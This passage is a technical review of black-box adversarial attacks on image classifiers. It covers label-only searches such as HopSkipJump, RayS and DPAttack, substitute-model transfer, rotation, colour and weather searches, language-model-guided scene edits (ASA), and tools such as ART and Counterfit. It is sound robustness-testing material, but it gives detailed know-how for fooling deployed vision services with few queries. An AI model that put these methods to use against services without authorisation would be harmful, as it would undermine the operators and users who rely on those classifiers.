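A distance of 9.75 amounts to about 6 brightness levels out of 255 for each color value, and 0.84 to about half a level. HopSkipJump got closer to the original in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. Targeted errors remained hard for both. Chen and colleagues suggest that a search starting from an arbitrary picture of the chosen class can get stuck where every small change makes the result worse, even though a better result exists elsewhere.

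A second version of HopSkipJump minimizes the largest change to any pixel. The median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 73 queries to make a ResNet-50 misclassify an image when no pixel could change by more than 0.05. The two attacks were tested on different images, but working without scores took at least ten times as many queries.

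### Getting under 100 queries

Several later methods use labels to compute a number that the tool can reduce. They choose a direction from the original picture and measure the distance along it to the first misclassified image. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, so it can replace the margin. But each measurement needs its own binary search.

RayS (2020) uses this idea under a per-pixel cap. It considers only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with every value moving up, then tries reversing progressively smaller blocks of values and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance to an error. ADBA (2024) avoids most of the halvings by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one causes an error there, that direction is better, and ADBA doesn't need to find exactly where either crosses the boundary.

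*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a still faster method, DPAttack, which also improves the starting direction. DPAttack builds this direction from the picture's own mix of coarse and fine detail, without any queries. Within each patch of the resulting pattern, all the values move the same way. DPAttack then reverses whole groups of patches, so on an ImageNet picture it handles roughly 6,000 to 20,000 patches instead of 150,528 separate values. It doesn't have to get most values right, because earlier work cited in the paper found that the correct direction for the most influential 20 to 30 percent was enough to fool models on more than 70 percent of pictures.

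The tests used 200 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50. Each method could change each pixel by at most 0.05, and any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each method succeeded.

| Method | Within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 89.5 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 93.5 |
| DPAttack | 55.0 | 66.0 | 97.5 |

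The version of DPAttack in the table uses about 15 queries per picture to choose a patch size. With a fixed size, DPAttack succeeded on 37.0 percent of pictures within ten queries, so much of its success must come from the starting pattern.

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. Liu and colleagues report a 21.0 percent success rate within 5,000 queries. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the median change after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so well over half the pictures were within the cap of 0.05. The two groups used different pictures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so Liu and colleagues may have run HopSkipJump with unsuitable settings. DPAttack's lead over RayS and ADBA is smaller but more believable.

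Targeted searches still take thousands of queries. A method like RayS first needs a direction that reaches the chosen class, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how rare those are. On ImageNet, they took directions pointing from the original image towards a picture of the chosen class, keeping only whether each value should go up or down. Of these directions, 10.1 percent reached the class, compared with 0.5 percent when the picture came from an unrelated class. Their method makes many variants of the reference picture by rotating it, cropping it, shifting its colors or adding noise, and tests each resulting direction with a single query. When a direction works, the method refines it as RayS does.

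On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0 percent of pictures and HopSkipJump on 51.8 percent. On ImageNet, they succeeded on 40.2 and 35.5 percent, even with a much looser cap of 0.2. Using thirty reference pictures of the chosen class instead of one raised GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate to 77.4 percent, a far larger gain than switching from HopSkipJump to GuidedRay had brought there. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Yuan and colleagues succeeded on only 5.7 percent of pictures.

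### Services that return the top few scores

A service that returns its top few scores gives away more than a bare label, so attacks on it ought to do better. Suya and colleagues found that existing methods did worse. They ran targeted searches of up to 100,000 queries in which the tool saw only the winning class and its score. They compared three methods:

- the version of NES that Ilyas and colleagues had designed for this kind of feedback
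- their own adaptation of Square Attack
- SignFlip, a label-only method that keeps the chosen class on top throughout and ignores the score

The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip did better than both through most of the range.

The extra score cannot have made the task harder. Every response that contains the top score also contains the label, so a tool could ignore the scores and run SignFlip. The weak results show only that researchers had not yet found a good way to use a partial list of scores.

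Attacks that use only the top few scores have plenty of room for improvement. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20 percent of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores succeed almost 100 percent of the time. A method that made good use of the top few scores should fall between the two. They tried adding the score to label-only attacks and found that this was not straightforward. Until a better method exists, anyone testing a service that returns only the top few scores should also run a label-only attack, because testing with NES alone would make the service look safer than it is.

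### Using another model as a guide

A tester can also avoid most queries by running an ordinary gradient attack on a substitute model and sending the target only the finished image, in the hope that the target misclassifies it too.

One way to get a substitute, published by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in 2017, is to generate artificial pictures, ask the target to label them, and train the substitute on the results. Brendel and colleagues noted that this worked well on handwritten digits, where the pictures in each class look much alike, but that nobody had shown it working on more varied photographs. Six years later, Suya and colleagues still found that such methods failed on complex image tasks. Newer methods for copying a model without any of its training data are more promising, but one of them needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. A tester would have to make those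 queries only once, and could then use the copy for any number of pictures.

Public models take much less work to use as substitutes, because somebody else has already trained them. How well they work depends on how closely they resemble the target and how much the tester optimizes the image before sending it. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the network DenseNet-201. The images fooled the local substitutes almost at once, so a tester watching only those models would have stopped there. With one method, continuing the attack raised the success rate on the target from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent. On an adversarially trained model, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving on the substitute.

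A change that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made on a group of substitute models transferred up to 100 percent of the time in certain scenarios. They also note that training the target on adversarial images from several other models, as a defense, had stopped nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition.

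### Transfer first, then search

Hybrid methods combine substitutes with queries. Some start the query search from an image made on a substitute, or use the substitute to choose which directions to try. Others use the target's outputs to improve the substitute.

Suya and colleagues tested a simple hybrid with four substitutes and a target that returned all its scores. They first tried images made on the substitutes against the target, and ran Square Attack only on the pictures for which this failed. The hybrid succeeded on every picture with an average of 117 queries, while Square Attack alone needed an average of 2,317 to do the same. ODS-RGF, a more elaborate hybrid that uses the substitutes to choose search directions, averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7 percent of pictures.

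The low average probably combines many pictures that need only one query with a few that need thousands. For example, if 95 percent transferred on the first query and the rest took the usual 2,317, the average would be about 117.

Substitute models also help when the target returns only a label. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe ARS-OPT, which measures the distance to the nearest error along a direction and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. It builds up momentum from earlier rounds, so one poor estimate does less harm. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds the gradients of one or more substitutes to its random probes. It uses the target's answers to measure how much each gradient helps and gives little weight to poor ones.

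The table shows the average ℓ2 distance after 2,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images, where any wrong label counts as a success. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network and Swin is a vision transformer.

| Method | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 45.86 |
| ARS-OPT, no substitute | 46.60 | 41.91 |
| PARS-OPT, one substitute | 14.02 | 29.26 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 12.73 |

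Momentum alone made little difference at this stage, though ARS-OPT was ahead of HopSkipJump on both models by 10,000 queries. Substitutes made a very large difference, but how much they helped depended on the kind of network used. For Inception-v4, the single substitute was a closely related network. For Swin, it was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which helped much less until Xu and colleagues added ConViT, a transformer. In targeted attacks on Swin, the ResNet-50 gave almost no benefit. GreedyPixel had the same problem with its substitute.

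PARS-OPT also did well against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Using two substitutes, it brought 78.8 percent of pictures under a fixed distance limit within 10,000 queries, compared with 30.7 percent for ARS-OPT, which used none. Neither substitute was a CLIP model, so a substitute can help even when it differs considerably from the target.

### What the preparation costs

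Query counts leave out the work a tester does beforehand. Downloading a public model takes little effort, but some methods train a network to produce promising changes. CGAttack uses substitute models to learn which changes tend to cause errors in a given picture, then queries the target to adjust part of what it learned. MCGAttack also trains on a series of substitutes so that it can adapt quickly to a new target.

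In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) timed both methods, along with two other methods that need training, to compare them with their own search, which edits the scene instead of the pixels. They used a server with an Nvidia B200, a fast data-center chip. All four methods received confidence scores and could send at most 100 queries per picture.

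| Method | Training beforehand | Time per picture | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 11 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 18.6% | 4.1% |
| DIFAttack | 1.4 hours | 3.3 minutes | 46.7% | 23.9% |
| CGAttack | 4.3 hours | 12.2 minutes | 44.0% | 19.5% |
| MCGAttack | 19.3 hours | 17.5 minutes | 82.6% | 23.8% |

On ResNet-50, MCGAttack's successful runs averaged only 4.2 queries, so its training had nearly removed the need to search. On Swin, it succeeded no more often than DIFAttack, which trains in a fourteenth of the time. How much the training helps depends on the target model, as did the usefulness of the substitutes in Xu and colleagues' tests.

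MCGAttack's 19.3 hours of training matter less as the number of pictures grows. Over 1,000 pictures, they average just over a minute each. The time spent on each picture does not shrink, and after 66 pictures it totals more than the training time.

Preparing an attack to need fewer queries often takes much longer than making the queries it saves. When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019, Google's Cloud Vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the 73 queries that Square Attack averaged on ResNet-50 would take about two and a half seconds. MCGAttack computes for more than 17 minutes per picture to avoid most of them. Such preparation makes sense only when queries are expensive, or when the operator would notice or block a longer search.

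Even with a limit of 100 queries, a tester may not need an attack that requires training. Within that limit, DPAttack fooled a ResNet-50 on 66.0 percent of pictures using only labels and no training, well above CGAttack's 44.0 percent after more than four hours of training. The figures are only roughly comparable, because DPAttack's pictures and test conditions differed from those of Song and colleagues.

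## Can everyday changes to a picture cause the error?

The searches described so far change pixels in patterns that no camera would produce. Everyday changes, such as tilting the phone, standing a little to the left or taking the photo on a foggy day, can also make a classifier fail. Many of these changes can be described with only a few numbers, so a tool has far fewer possibilities to search.

### Rotation and shift

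Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10 percent of the picture's size in each direction. A rotation by θ degrees followed by a shift of δu and δv moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the center, to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

Rotating a picture by 30 degrees without shifting it moves a pixel 100 places to the right of the center to (86.6, 50), about 52 places away. Most positions in the picture then have a different value, so the usual limits on pixel changes are no use here, and the test limits the angle and the shift instead.

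Engstrom and colleagues looked for the worst combination of angle and shift in three ways:

- Grid search tries 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts in every combination, which makes 775 versions of each picture.
- Worst-of-ten tries ten random combinations and keeps the one that the classifier handles worst.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's cost.

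The first two need only the classifier's answers, so a tester could also run them against a commercial service. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50.

| Pictures | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
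| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On ImageNet, the grid search made the network misclassify roughly 59 percent of the pictures it had originally got right. Trying ten random changes did so for about 37 percent. The gradient search had full access to the model and took 200 steps, but on both sets of photographs it did no better than a single random change.

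Gradients are useful for choosing changes to pixel values because there are too many combinations to try. Even if each of 150,528 values could only go up or down, there would be 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible pictures. Rotation and shift together have only three parameters, so a tool can cover the whole range fairly densely without gradients. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) repeated the comparison and also found the most errors with a 775-point grid.

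The gradient is also a poor guide here. It points in the direction that increases the loss from the current angle and shift, so following it leads to the nearest peak. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual photographs, they found many peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. The plots for handwritten digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that caused errors were often not next to one another. A network might fail at 8 and 20 degrees, for example, but give the right answer at 14.

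Rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, but this missing content is not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues placed each photograph on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on pictures of that kind. Grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.6 to 15.4 percent.

A 30-degree tilt is more than most people would produce by accident, but much smaller changes can matter too. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera to test large modern models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. These models turn a picture into a representation, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify or compare it. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40 percent of test pictures. A changed representation does not always change the final label, so this figure is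 not an error rate.

Some networks by design ignore shifts in which the pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. When a real camera moves, new content enters the view instead, and Shifman and Weiss could still fool those networks with a realistic one-pixel shift 11 percent of the time. Their remedy reduced the rate for leading models to under 5 percent and lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer that also withstood worst-case realistic shifts better than Swin and two other public transformers. The weakness therefore depends partly on a model's design, but it remained in widely used models.

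A test can easily miss the error if it doesn't search for changes that cause it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on fixed sets of altered pictures and found that rotation reduced accuracy only slightly, while changes in viewpoint and scale reduced it much more. Under rotation, a large version got 57.4 percent right and a small one 30.1 percent. Some of that gap may reflect the larger model's better accuracy in general.

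### Color, blur and weather as adjustable settings

Rotation is one case of the general scheme in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A function G takes a picture x and a short list a of settings, and returns the altered picture G(x, a). The tool searches for settings that change the classifier's answer. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) lists how many settings each change needs: one for hue or rotation, two for a shift, two for brightness and contrast together, and three for a patch that covers part of the picture.

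Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, give simple formulas for four changes to color and light:

- Brightness adds the same number to every pixel value.
- Contrast multiplies every pixel value by the same factor.
- Saturation multiplies the strength of every color by the same factor, and a factor of zero leaves a gray picture.
- Hue turns every color by the same angle around the color wheel.

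Each setting has a minimum and maximum permitted value, and this range limits the change as a perturbation budget would. Hosseini and Poovendran had earlier searched over hue and saturation in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018). They shifted every pixel's color by the same amount, which preserved outlines and shading and kept the object recognizable, although large shifts made some pictures look unnatural.

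Blur and weather work in the same way. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, and one number sets how far the average reaches. A simple fog effect mixes the picture with a pale layer:

x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·F

Here F is the brightness of the fog and t is its thickness. With F = 0.9 and t = 0.4, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.48 and a light pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.84. The gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36, so edges become fainter, as they do in real fog. Varying the fog across the picture is more realistic but adds more settings to search.

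The order of the changes also matters. If a pixel has a value of 0.4, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.9, while multiplying first gives 0.8. Hsiung and colleagues therefore searched over the order as well as the settings. When they combined changes to hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, a ResNet-50 classified 31.2 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly with the changes in random order and 20.6 percent when the search chose the order.

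In another test, they added the changes one at a time:

| Changes allowed | Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Hue | 50.9 |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8 |
| Hue, saturation and rotation | 33.4 |
| The same, with brightness | 25.8 |
| The same, with contrast | 21.1 |
| All five, with pixel noise | 0.0 |

Hue alone accounts for almost half of the drop that all five changes cause together. The search used gradients, with ten steps for each change. Gradient-based search did badly in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues, so a more thorough search over rotation would probably have found more errors.

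However, a black-box tool could not try every combination. Ten values for each of the five settings give 100,000 combinations, without counting different orders. The tool would have to sample at random or use the margin to guide the search, as it does with pixels.

Adversarial training on pixel noise did not help against these changes. The combined search reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained this way from 62.4 to 9.0 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary network under the same search. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar result on handwritten digits, where a grid search over rotations and shifts reduced the accuracy of a network trained on pixel noise to 1.2 percent.

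### Letting a language model propose the edits

Settings such as hue and fog thickness cover only changes that somebody has already written as a formula, and no short formula moves a teapot from a kitchen table to a garden wall. Image editors that follow written instructions can make this kind of change. Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), a method by Song and colleagues, uses such an editor. ASA searches over instructions, and the editor turns each one into a picture.

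ASA uses two publicly available models. Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model that also accepts pictures, writes the instructions, and FLUX.2 [klein] carries them out. The classifier must return confidence scores. Each round works like this:

1. The language model receives the original picture, its correct label and a record of earlier attempts. It writes three instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or light, and one for the object's material or color. It has orders not to replace the object or introduce another class.
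2. The editor applies each instruction to the original picture, which gives three new pictures.
3. ASA queries the classifier with each picture and ranks the instructions by margin.
4. A greedy step starts from the best instruction and adds the others one at a time. It keeps an addition only if the margin falls further.
5. ASA records which instruction did best and which did worse. In the next round, the language model writes more specific versions of the best one and avoids whatever the others had in common.

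Whenever the classifier gets a picture wrong, the language model compares that picture with the original before ASA accepts it. This verifier checks that the main object is still the same, that the picture is a believable result of the instruction, and that nothing else has changed. If it rejects the picture, it writes a sentence explaining why, and the search continues with that sentence in the record. The verifier is the same model that wrote the instructions, so it may make the same mistakes about whether the correct label still applies.

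Suppose the teapot starts with a margin of 0.60. Moving it to the garden wall lowers the margin to 0.30, evening haze to 0.18 and a copper finish to 0.41. The greedy step starts with the haze and adds the garden wall, which brings the margin to 0.05, so ASA keeps both. Adding the copper finish raises the margin to 0.09, so ASA leaves it out.

In the second round, ASA compares the combination of haze and garden wall with three new instructions. A new weather instruction added to the combination replaces the haze, because the combination can hold only one instruction of each kind. Greedy search takes little compute, but it can miss combinations that help only when all the parts are present. In this example, ASA never tries the copper finish with only the garden wall.

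The first round takes at most five queries, three for the separate instructions and two for the combinations. ASA and the methods Song and colleagues compared it with had the same limit of 100 queries per picture.

### Results on eight models

Song and colleagues tested ASA on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The targets included two networks with state-space layers, which process a picture as a sequence and carry a running summary from one step to the next. The last column gives the best result among AdvFlow, DIFAttack, CGAttack and MCGAttack, the four methods whose preparation times Song and colleagues also measured.

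| Target | Type | ASA success (%) | Average queries | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 94.1 | 9.1 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 87.2 | 13.8 | 49.4 |
| Swin | transformer | 89.3 | 12.8 | 23.9 |
| DeiT | transformer | 88.0 | 11.7 | 26.6 |
| Vision Mamba | state-space | 90.9 | 11.2 | 32.1 |
| MambaVision | state-space | 77.9 | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | adversarially trained | 95.9 | 7.8 | 44.3 |
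| Inception-v3 | adversarially trained | 97.7 | 6.1 | 52.8 |

ASA did best against the two adversarially trained networks, which fits the earlier results on rotation and color. Those networks also have older designs than most of the others, so their training may not fully explain the result.

ASA needs no prior training and took 26 seconds per picture, while the other methods took minutes. Its advantage in success rate is harder to judge because it may redraw the whole background, while most of the other methods can change pixels only within a limit. The comparison shows that allowing scene edits makes errors much easier to find, but it does not show that ASA's search method is better than MCGAttack's.

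The query averages include only successful searches. If every failed search used all 100 queries, the average over all pictures would be about 33 for MambaVision and about 8 for the adversarially trained Inception-v3.

An instruction can also give a false success if it names something from another class. For example, if the instruction puts a teapot beside a lake, a classifier that answers "lakeside" has not really made a mistake, because "lakeside" is an ImageNet class. Song and colleagues found such names in 0.9 to 6.5 percent of the instructions and counted the search as a failure if the classifier chose the named class.

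They also tested the finished pictures from one model on ten others. Pictures made on Swin fooled a ResNet-50 56.1 percent of the time and MambaVision 36.7 percent. Two earlier methods, ACA and DiffAttack, fooled the other models more often on average, but they use the first model's gradients, which ASA does not need.

Mistakes on unaltered pictures cannot account for much of this transfer. AdvFlow's pictures, which were made on Swin and had changes that were much harder to see, fooled the ResNet-50 only 6.1 percent of the time and MambaVision 0.7 percent. If either model had already misclassified many of the originals, and those errors had counted, AdvFlow's figures would have been higher.

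### Using the same edits on other pictures

An edit that makes a model misclassify one picture of a teapot might also work on every other picture of a teapot. To test this, Song and colleagues applied the instructions that had worked on the first set of pictures, unchanged, to 21,500 other ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 430 classes. They used each instruction only on photographs from the class where it had first worked.

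They ran the full method and two reduced versions. The first reduced version removes the greedy step. The second also removes the guidance about kinds of edit and the feedback from earlier attempts, leaving no structured search. The table shows the percentage of photographs misclassified, averaged over eleven models.

| Model used to find the edits | No structured search | No greedy step | Full method |
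|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 31.1 | 35.3 | 43.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 31.3 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Vision Mamba | 26.7 | 35.5 | 41.8 |

Song and colleagues conclude that vision models have reusable weaknesses to particular natural changes. The full method beats both reduced versions every time, but the 42 to 44 percent figure is not the share of errors that the edits caused.

The count includes every edited photograph that a model misclassified, and Song and colleagues describe no step to remove photographs that the model would have misclassified without the edit. Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 24 percent of unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ResNet-50 in the reuse test misclassified 49.5 percent of the photographs with the edits found on Swin. If the 21,500 photographs are about as hard as ImageNet, up to half of those errors would have occurred without any edit. The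 version without structured search reached 33.4 percent on the same model, about 9 points above the 24 percent for unaltered pictures.

The differences between models also suggest that ordinary errors make up much of the total. When the edits were found on Swin, Swin misclassified only 36.7 percent of the photographs, far fewer than the ResNet-50 did, even though edits should work best on the model they were found on. Edits found on ConvNeXt and Vision Mamba ranked the targets in almost the same order, with the adversarially trained Inception-v3 always the worst and MambaVision always the best. Each target's overall accuracy seems to matter more than which model the edits came from.

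The gap between the full method and the reduced versions is also uncertain because, when a version found no working instruction for a class, all 50 photographs in that class counted as correctly classified. A weaker search therefore gets a lower error rate even if the instructions it finds are just as harmful. If the full method had instructions for 98 percent of the classes and the version without structured search had them for 75 percent, their error rates within those classes would be 44.3 and 41.5 percent with the Swin edits. That gap is much smaller than the one between their rates across all classes, 43.4 and 31.1 percent.

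### What editing does by itself

An image editor can leave small flaws even when no change is intended, and those flaws might cause a classifier to make errors. The version of ASA without structured search does not measure this effect, because its instructions had already caused a model to misclassify once. A proper control would use edits chosen without regard to whether they cause errors.

Earlier work on edited pictures includes such controls. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) also used a language model to alter a picture's description and an image editor to redraw the picture to match, but they did not use the classifier's predictions to choose the edits. They first ran each picture through the editor without asking for any change. This left the accuracy of a ResNet-50 unchanged at 79.9 percent and shifted that of three other models by less than half a point. The actual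 edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points.

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control by adding noise to animal pictures and having the editor remove it. This lowered the accuracy of models trained on labeled ImageNet pictures by 0.7 to 2.1 points, while making the background busier lowered it by 4.9 to 13.4 points. Without extra training on ImageNet, CLIP lost 4.9 points from the control alone, so the editor's effect is not negligible for every model.

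To keep ordinary errors out of their results, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, started with pictures that a group of models nearly always got right. Average accuracy on the originals was 97.7 percent. Redrawing the background from a description of the original picture lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and their most harmful textured background lowered it by 16.2. When they used a ResNet-50's gradients to search for harmful backgrounds, average accuracy over seven models fell by 76.1 points. Most of that drop came from choosing the background to cause errors, since redrawing it without a search lowered accuracy far less.

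Malik and colleagues also found that LANCE sometimes distorted the object. Accuracy on its pictures still dropped sharply when the researchers masked out the background, so part of the 4 to 8 points came from damage to the object. ASA's verifier should catch the worst cases during the search. But in the reuse test, Song and colleagues applied the instructions to thousands of new photographs, and they do not mention running the verifier again.

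None of these studies used FLUX.2, so they give only a rough idea of how much error its flaws might cause. If the editor adds about 2 points and ordinary errors add 24, the reused edits would account for about 23 of the 49.5 points on the ResNet-50. That would be a substantial effect for instructions written for other pictures, but less than half of the reported rate. To measure the effect properly, Song and colleagues would need to run the same 21,500 photographs through the models twice more, once unedited and once after harmless edits chosen without looking at any classifier's predictions.

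## Which tools exist, and how is a test run set up?

Few testers need to program these searches themselves, because free software includes many of the published methods. Attack libraries collect the algorithms, and security tools wrap those libraries in commands that security teams can use without a background in machine learning. Test generators, which come from software engineering, search for images on which several models disagree or one model breaks a rule it should follow.

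### Attack libraries

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the library covers evasion, which means changing an input to change the model's behavior, and attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or expose private training data. The evasion attacks in its documentation include ZOO, SimBA, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a search over rotations and shifts. ART also contains defenses, so a tester can run the same attack with and without them.

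The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a wrapper called BlackBoxClassifier for models whose internals the tester can't see. The tester supplies a function that takes images and returns predictions, and specifies the image size, the number of classes and, optionally, the range of pixel values. The function can run a model on the same computer or send each image to a web service, and the attack code is the same either way.

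Foolbox concentrates on gradient attacks and label-only attacks. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber et al., 2020) describes a rewrite that lets one version of each attack run on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three common frameworks for building neural networks. This shared code makes studies easier to compare, although a tester can still choose unsuitable settings.

### Counterfit and Arsenal

Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021, having developed it from attack scripts that its staff had written for individual models. At the launch, Microsoft reported a survey in which 25 of 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Counterfit takes most of its attacks from other libraries, originally ART and, for text models, TextAttack. Its commands resemble those of Metasploit, a program that security teams already use to attack ordinary software. A team can rerun the same attacks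 on its models and compare the logs to see whether a fix has worked.

Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) announced an update to *Counterfit* that added attacks with full access to the model and everyday edits from AugLy, a library for altering pictures and other media. Counterfit's attack list has about 30 of these edits, including blur, rotation and an emoji pasted over the picture. The list does not include Square Attack, one of the most efficient searches, although ART does, so a model that passes every listed attack has not been tested against it.

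Arsenal, which MITRE (2023) developed with Microsoft, makes these attacks part of a simulated break-in. It is a plug-in for CALDERA, MITRE's platform that automatically imitates attackers on a computer network. According to MITRE, Arsenal can look for model files and running model services, gain access to a service, and then use Counterfit to attack it. This covers a risk that a test of the classifier alone would miss. An attacker who finds the model file on a badly protected server can use gradients and doesn't need a black-box search.

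### Test generators

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct answer. For images, a person usually has to supply that answer, which limits the number of tests. Test generators avoid this by checking whether models disagree with each other or whether an output breaks a rule.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compared several models that had been trained for the same task. Their method starts with a picture that all the models put in class c, picks one model j, and searches for a change that makes j disagree with the rest. It maximizes

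Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is model k's score for class c. The first two terms keep the other models' scores high while lowering model j's score. In the last term, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that no test picture has yet activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The method follows gradients, so it needs full access to every model. It changes pictures only in ways that might happen with a camera, such as different lighting or dark spots that imitate dirt on the lens.

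The last term is meant to increase neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test picture. If a network has five neurons, and one picture activates the first and second while another activates the second and fourth, the two pictures cover three of the five, or 60 percent. The idea comes from code coverage, which measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. A fault in a line that no test runs will go unnoticed, and Pei and colleagues argued that the same could be true of a neuron that no test activates.

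*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tests networks that steer a car. It alters road pictures with rain, fog, blur, rotation and similar changes, and combines the changes that increase neuron coverage. The steering angle should stay roughly the same, so a picture counts as a failure if the squared steering error exceeds a chosen multiple of the model's average squared error on unaltered pictures.

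*TensorFuzz*, by Odena and Goodfellow (2018), makes random changes to pictures and keeps a changed picture to alter further if it produces activity inside the network unlike any seen so far. Odena and Goodfellow used it to find numerical errors, and to find pictures that a network classified differently from a copy that stored numbers less precisely. Companies often deploy such copies because they run faster, so comparing the two is useful even when nobody is attacking the model.

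Someone with only black-box access cannot measure neuron coverage, but can still check for disagreements between models and for broken rules. Both checks can miss errors. Models that all make the same mistake will not disagree, and a model that steers wrongly in both sunshine and fog may still give the same angle for both and so break no rule.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Coverage is useful only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the model misclassified (*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*). They suggested that coverage had looked useful in earlier work because the methods used there also searched for errors, as the first two terms of DeepXplore's objective do.

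Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards higher coverage to standard gradient attacks. The resulting test sets revealed fewer faults, looked less natural, and skewed the models' wrong answers towards fewer classes.

One reply is that the original measure is too crude. A neuron needs to exceed the threshold only once, so an ordinary set of pictures can cover most of a network, which makes it hard to tell a good test set from a poor one. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the test pictures reach. But when Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared various coverage measures with model quality, they found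 no consistent relationship.

Other researchers measure coverage without counting neurons one at a time. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) measure how far the network's internal activity on a picture is from its activity on the training pictures, which they call surprise. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) look at how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, because neurons in a network do not work independently. These measures have a better rationale and may help a tester choose varied pictures. Even so, a high coverage figure is not good evidence that a model is safe, and a tester who wants to find errors should search for them directly.

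### Which tools are still maintained?

| Tool | Latest recorded activity | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ART | release in July 2025, code change in December 2025 | usable, with slow updates |
| Foolbox | release in March 2024 | usable, but may need older software |
| Counterfit | code change in October 2023 | mainly of historical interest |
| Arsenal | code change in August 2023 | depends on Counterfit |
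| NRTK | new documentation in April 2026 | active, for natural changes only |

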